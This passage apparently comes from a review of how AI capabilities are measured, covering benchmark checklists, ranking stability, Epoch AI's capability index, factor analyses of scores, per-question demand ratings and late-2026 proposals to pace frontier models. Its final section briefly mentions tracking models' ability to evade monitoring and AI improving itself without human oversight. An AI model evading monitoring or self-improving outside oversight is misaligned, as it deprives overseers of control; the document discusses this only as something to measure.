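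Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, each with a checklist:

1. Define what the benchmark measures, including what it leaves out, and score separate components separately.
2. Measure only that. If the test requires a strict answer format, check whether models fail because of the format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task. Exams taken without a calculator use convenient numbers, so they don't show how a model handles awkward ones.
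4. When reusing an older dataset, explain its weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions.
5. Prepare for contamination by testing for it and keeping some items back.
6. Report uncertainty and justify the number of items.
7. Analyse the errors to see whether models fail for reasons unrelated to the ability.
8. Explain why the tasks and scoring rule are a good measure of the ability.

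They don't expect every benchmark to meet every point, and they suggest that authors publish the completed checklist with reasons for anything they skipped. The seventh recommendation would have helped in the Apple dispute, because inspecting the failed River Crossing attempts could have revealed that some of the puzzles had no solution.

### When a ranking is enough

Some researchers doubt that this much theory is necessary. Computer vision made rapid progress with ImageNet although nobody had a settled theory of image recognition. Salaudeen and Hardt argue that stable rankings are enough to track engineering progress. Freiesleben and Zezulka agree that the ImageNet evidence supports conclusions about rankings much better than conclusions about absolute accuracy, and they cite a study in which 16 ImageNet models kept nearly the same order on other image tasks.

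Practical users may need even less. Harding and Sharadin imagine that an auctioneer employs Kevin to check only vases he has already memorised. Kevin can't detect forgeries in general, but he does this job well. Likewise, a company choosing a model to fill in tax forms needs a score that predicts accuracy on tax forms, and it can check that prediction directly without deciding whether the model reasons.

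This is a good answer for anyone choosing between models for a known purpose, provided that the ranking is stable. But in the Fragile Families Challenge, a different model came first more than half the time when researchers repeatedly resampled the test data for school grades. The company also has to decide what level of accuracy is worth paying for and estimate what mistakes would cost, and no ranking provides that information.

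Rankings are less useful when people don't know in advance how they will use a model. Nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task, so users need scores that predict performance on untested ones, and those predictions depend on a view of which tasks are similar. Rankings also can't establish whether a model has crossed a threshold. A ranking can show which model writes the most convincing phishing emails, but not whether those emails would fool anyone. Harding and Sharadin note that, for some harmful capabilities, a single success may be enough to cause concern.

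## Estimating capabilities from many scores at once, 2025 and 2026

A single benchmark is a poor predictor of how a model will do on untested tasks, partly because it covers a narrow range of difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that the first GPT and its more capable successor GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while o1 and o3 would probably both do extremely well on the easier WinoGrande. In 2025 and 2026, researchers therefore tried to infer what models can do from the pattern of their results on many tests.

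### One scale for models and benchmarks

Ho and colleagues, at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, put models and benchmarks on the same scale with this equation:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and the slope $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The equation has the same form as the one behind AdvScore, but it applies to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. A score of 50% again means that capability equals difficulty.

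In an invented example, two benchmarks each have a slope of 1. Model A scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. It scores 12% on the hard benchmark, which is therefore about two units more difficult, because $\ln(0.12/0.88) \approx -2$. Model B was tested only on the hard benchmark and scores 50%, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty and is about two units above A's. The equation then predicts that B would score $\sigma(2)$, or 88%, on the easy benchmark.

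Only the differences between capability and difficulty affect the scores, so many sets of numbers fit them equally well:

| Version of the scale | Model A | Model B | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Slope | Predicted score for B on the easy benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 88% |
| Everything plus 100 | 100 | 102 | 100 | 102 | 1 | 88% |
| Everything times 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0.1 | 88% |

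The scale thus has no natural zero or unit, so researchers have to choose both. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, o1-mini 2.16 and GPT-5 2.65. This places o1-mini about halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but it doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 1.7 times as capable as GPT-4, because a different choice of zero would change that ratio. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, in different units. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4.

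The 2025 study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. A computer searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. The method only works if enough models have taken the same benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues left out any model with three or fewer scores. Their estimates are least certain for the newest benchmarks, because it is difficult to tell how hard a benchmark is when nearly every model fails it.

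The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an outside measure used to check it. The 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison accounted for a median of 62%.

Epoch AI also uses the index to track the pace of progress, and reports that the best score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Ho and colleagues had found a similar acceleration, but when they ran their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average. METR's horizons also began to grow faster in 2024, which makes it less likely that the acceleration is a false alarm.

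A single capability number leaves out what individual models are especially good at. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than the equation predicted, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test with images. Gemini models tended to show the reverse pattern. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found that two numbers per model explain most of the variation in such scores. The first resembles the general index, and he named the second "Claudiness" because it is high for models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

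### When the main ability is size

Factor models look for several abilities at once. They extend the equation that Sühr and colleagues applied to a personality questionnaire:

$$x = Lf + e$$

Here $x$ lists a model's scores on all the tests, $f$ lists its levels on a few unobserved abilities, called factors, and $L$ contains the loadings that link the factors to the scores. The term $e$ is the part of each score that the factors don't explain and that is specific to that test. In exploratory analysis, researchers choose the number of factors, and software finds the loadings that best reproduce the correlations between tests. Researchers then name each factor based on the tests that load on it.

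Larger models do better on most tests, so the factor that explains the most variation in scores can reflect model size. Ilić and Gignac studied 591 language models in 2024 and found a factor on which every test loaded heavily. They named it "Artificial General Ability", after the general factor in human intelligence research. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) suspected that this factor mostly reflected the number of parameters. Psychologists never had to allow for such a variable because people have no equivalent of a parameter count.

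Kearns used results that Hugging Face had collected for its Open LLM Leaderboard, covering 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. An ordinary factor model produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors explained. A curve based on the logarithm of the parameter count accounted for 47% of the differences between models on that factor, so the factor was largely a measure of model size.

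Researchers also have scaling laws, equations that predict a model's performance from its size or training. Kearns built one into the factor model by letting size influence each ability:

$$f_j = w \log n_j + \epsilon_j$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of parameters in model $j$, $w$ is the effect of size on the ability, and $\epsilon_j$ is how far the model's ability is above or below the level predicted from its size. Kearns also converted the scores so that each one followed an S-shaped curve, rising from the level of guessing towards 100%.

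Three factors then replaced the dominant one, explaining 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first loads most on tasks such as counting objects, the second on tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the third on tasks such as tracking objects as people swap them. Kearns takes this as evidence that the general factor was a proxy for size. But the S-shaped conversion had already produced almost the same three factors without the size term, with shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. Size also still accounts for 38% to 55% of the differences on each factor. The results support the warning about size better than the claim to have separated size from ability.

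To see whether the estimated abilities carry over to new tasks, Kearns left out one task at a time. The other 18 supplied the ability estimates, the lower-scoring 80% of models showed how these related to the missing task, and Kearns then predicted the scores of the top 20%. The main rival used principal components, combinations of scores that capture as much variation as possible without allowing for errors peculiar to one test. These are the average squared errors on the converted scale:

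| Prediction based on | Error for the top 20% of models |
|---|---|
| Factors combined with size | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 1.473 |
| Size alone | 3.561 |

The combined model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of that difference comes from one task, working out when someone could have been somewhere. The experiment gives good reason to use other test results as well as model size when predicting a score, but it doesn't show which way of combining them is best.

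### Whether tests of the same ability agree

The theories of construct validity that Freiesleben compares allow a simpler check, which needs only a table of correlations. If two tests measure the same ability, models that do well on one should do well on the other. Psychologists call this convergent evidence. Discriminant evidence is a weaker correlation between tests of different abilities. Without it, there is little reason to think a mathematics test measures mathematics in particular.

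In *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?*, Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) grouped 37 benchmarks by the human ability each one supposedly tests. They calculated rank correlations across 52 models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. A value of 1 means two tests rank the models in the same order, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

| Tests | Ability both should measure | Rank correlation |
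|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA and RACE | understanding | 0.88 |
| GSM8K and MATH | mathematical reasoning | 0.86 |
| SIQA and HellaSwag | common sense | 0.20 |
| SIQA and PIQA | common sense | 0.06 |

The first two rows are convergent evidence. The last two are evidence against treating "common sense" as one ability, at least in small models. SIQA covers social situations and PIQA covers physical ones, and a model's rank on one test barely predicts its rank on the other.

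A correlation of 0.86 between two mathematics tests is less impressive if every pair of tests correlates strongly. In Kearns's data, the average correlation over all pairs of tasks was 0.64, and it was still 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of model size. But the pairs varied widely. The correlation was 0.93 between two similar tasks, answering questions about a table of penguins and about a list of coloured objects, but 0.11 between judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible and working out who is lying. This contrast is discriminant evidence, because model size or general quality alone would not produce it.

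Scores on two tests can also correlate because the tests share a format. Psychologists separate format from ability by measuring several abilities in several ways, a design known as multitrait-multimethod. Suppose models answer mathematics and history questions, both as multiple choice and in their own words. If multiple-choice mathematics scores correlate more strongly with multiple-choice history scores than with written mathematics scores, the scores depend more on format than on subject. All of Kearns's tasks were multiple choice, so skill with lettered options, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found to differ widely between models, may account for part of the correlations. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, adapt the design to language models, but their version covers properties such as the range of views a model expresses, and they rule out using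 it for logic, arithmetic or code.

### Rating what each question demands

Another approach starts from the questions, whereas all these methods start from scores. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that evaluators should care less about how well a system did on a test and more about what it can handle. For example, if a system solves 80% of a set of mazes, that figure depends on how many large mazes the tester included, while the size of the largest maze it reliably solves does not. Burden thinks the purpose of evaluation is to predict how a system will behave in use, and that such predictions require knowing what makes a task hard.

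Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, a study that includes Burden among its authors, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. A language model rates each question on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or above, following written descriptions of each level. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it contains.
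2. Evaluators run the model they want to test on the rated questions. For each scale, they plot its success against the level of demand and summarise the curve as an ability level.
3. They train a simple predictor on the ratings and the model's past successes and failures.
4. For a new question, they obtain its ratings and predict whether the model will succeed.

In one classic puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne then moves it to a box. The question of where Sally will look for it might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The scale for the amount of work accounts for small errors that add up over many steps, an issue in the dispute over Apple's puzzles. Getting ten simple additions all right is harder than getting one right, although it takes no more mathematical ability.

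Suppose a model has levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail because the question demands level 4 on the second ability and the model has only level 2. An average score can't be used to make this kind of forecast. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, but that figure is the same for the easiest problem and the hardest.

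Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and tested 15 models. Their predictor forecast success on individual questions better than two alternatives based on the questions' text, one using numerical summaries and the other a fine-tuned language model. Its advantage was largest on tasks and benchmarks it had not seen, where a forecast is most useful. The researchers also found that a model's knowledge levels depended mostly on its size. Training models to reason at length raised their levels on quantitative and logical reasoning and, more surprisingly, on understanding other minds. Many benchmarks lacked questions at some levels of the ability they were supposed to test, or also demanded other abilities.

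These levels have an advantage over factors and Epoch AI's index because a model's result doesn't depend on which other models the researchers tested. It does depend on the list of scales and on the rater. *Scales++* (2025), which uses similar ratings to choose smaller sets of test questions, used GPT-4o as the rater. Zhou and colleagues report that their language model's ratings agreed well with people's. They also describe the resulting explanations as causal, but their predictions can't support that claim. A high rating for logic may predict failure because logical questions also tend to be hard in some other way.

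### How other tests and models change the result

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in Epoch AI's index, even though the questions and answers would be the same. Including several closely related mathematics tests has much the same effect. To fix this, they suggest using results on individual questions, but many developers publish only averages.

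The choice of models also matters, because a factor found in one collection may not exist in another. Psychologists can usually treat the people they test as a sample from a stable population, but Kearns doubts that language models have one. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and new kinds of model keep replacing old ones. The more than 4,500 models on the leaderboard shared just 64 designs. Ilić and Gignac had cut 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove redundant ones, whereas Kearns kept every model with complete results. Zan and colleagues found that benchmarks formed different groups for models with 10 to 20 billion parameters than for smaller ones.

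Adding other models can even reverse the order of two models whose own results stay the same. Suppose a leaderboard averages each model's rank on three tests. Model A beats B on the first two, and B beats A on the third. Then someone enters C and D, which finish behind both on the first two tests but between them on the third:

| Model | Ranks with only A and B | Average | Ranks with C and D added | Average |
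|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 2 | 1.33 | 1, 1, 4 | 2.00 |
| B | 2, 2, 1 | 1.67 | 2, 2, 1 | 1.67 |

B now leads, although A still beats it on two of the three tests. C and D might be two copies of the same mediocre model.

Epoch AI's equation uses scores instead of ranks, which avoids this reversal, but other models still affect the result. In the earlier example, B was two units above A because A's scores put the benchmarks two units apart. If a third model scores 50% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one, its scores put the benchmarks only one unit apart. The best fit then places the benchmarks between one and two units apart, so B's estimated lead over A shrinks although nobody has retested either model.

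### Deciding when to hold back a model

In late 2026 the leading companies began to discuss using such measures to decide when to slow down. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December with that company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan wants to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight.

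Pretraining loss, $L$, measures how badly a model predicts held-out text after pretraining, the first stage of training. It is the average log-probability that the GSM1k researchers used to look for memorised questions, but with the sign reversed and calculated per token instead of per character. Researchers often report $e^L$, the perplexity, which is 8 if a model gives every correct token a probability of one in eight. Developers can use the loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it doesn't reflect the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which they train the model to solve problems and act as an assistant.

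Kaplan compares loss with a capability index. Anthropic had already used Epoch AI's method on public and internal benchmarks when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists these values for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
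|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart on the index, but a limit on loss would hardly distinguish them. It would also stop GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 is more capable. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Three versions of Claude Sonnet likewise had almost the same loss but index values of 130, 133 and 140. Each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the numbers.

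Kaplan also objects that developers could change a loss figure through their choice of training data or test format, and that a limit based on loss might lead them to use more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) illustrate the first problem with a model that never produces the letter Z, which could be extremely capable yet have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z. They still favour a limit as one part of a wider agreement, with independent auditors to look for such tricks. At present, outsiders depend on the companies for much of the evidence. Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), and the one from November scores well above Claude Fable 5.2.

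Replacing loss with the index would capture the effects of reinforcement learning but make a limit harder to define. A rule to stop at 170, for example, means little until someone specifies what models at that level can do, and refitting the index with new benchmarks could move a model across the limit even if the model itself had not changed. Kaplan proposes tracking overall capability, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, and sharing the data with OpenAI and other developers. Evasion of monitoring and research speedup bear more directly on the decision to stop than overall capability does, because they concern the risk that the limit is supposed to control.
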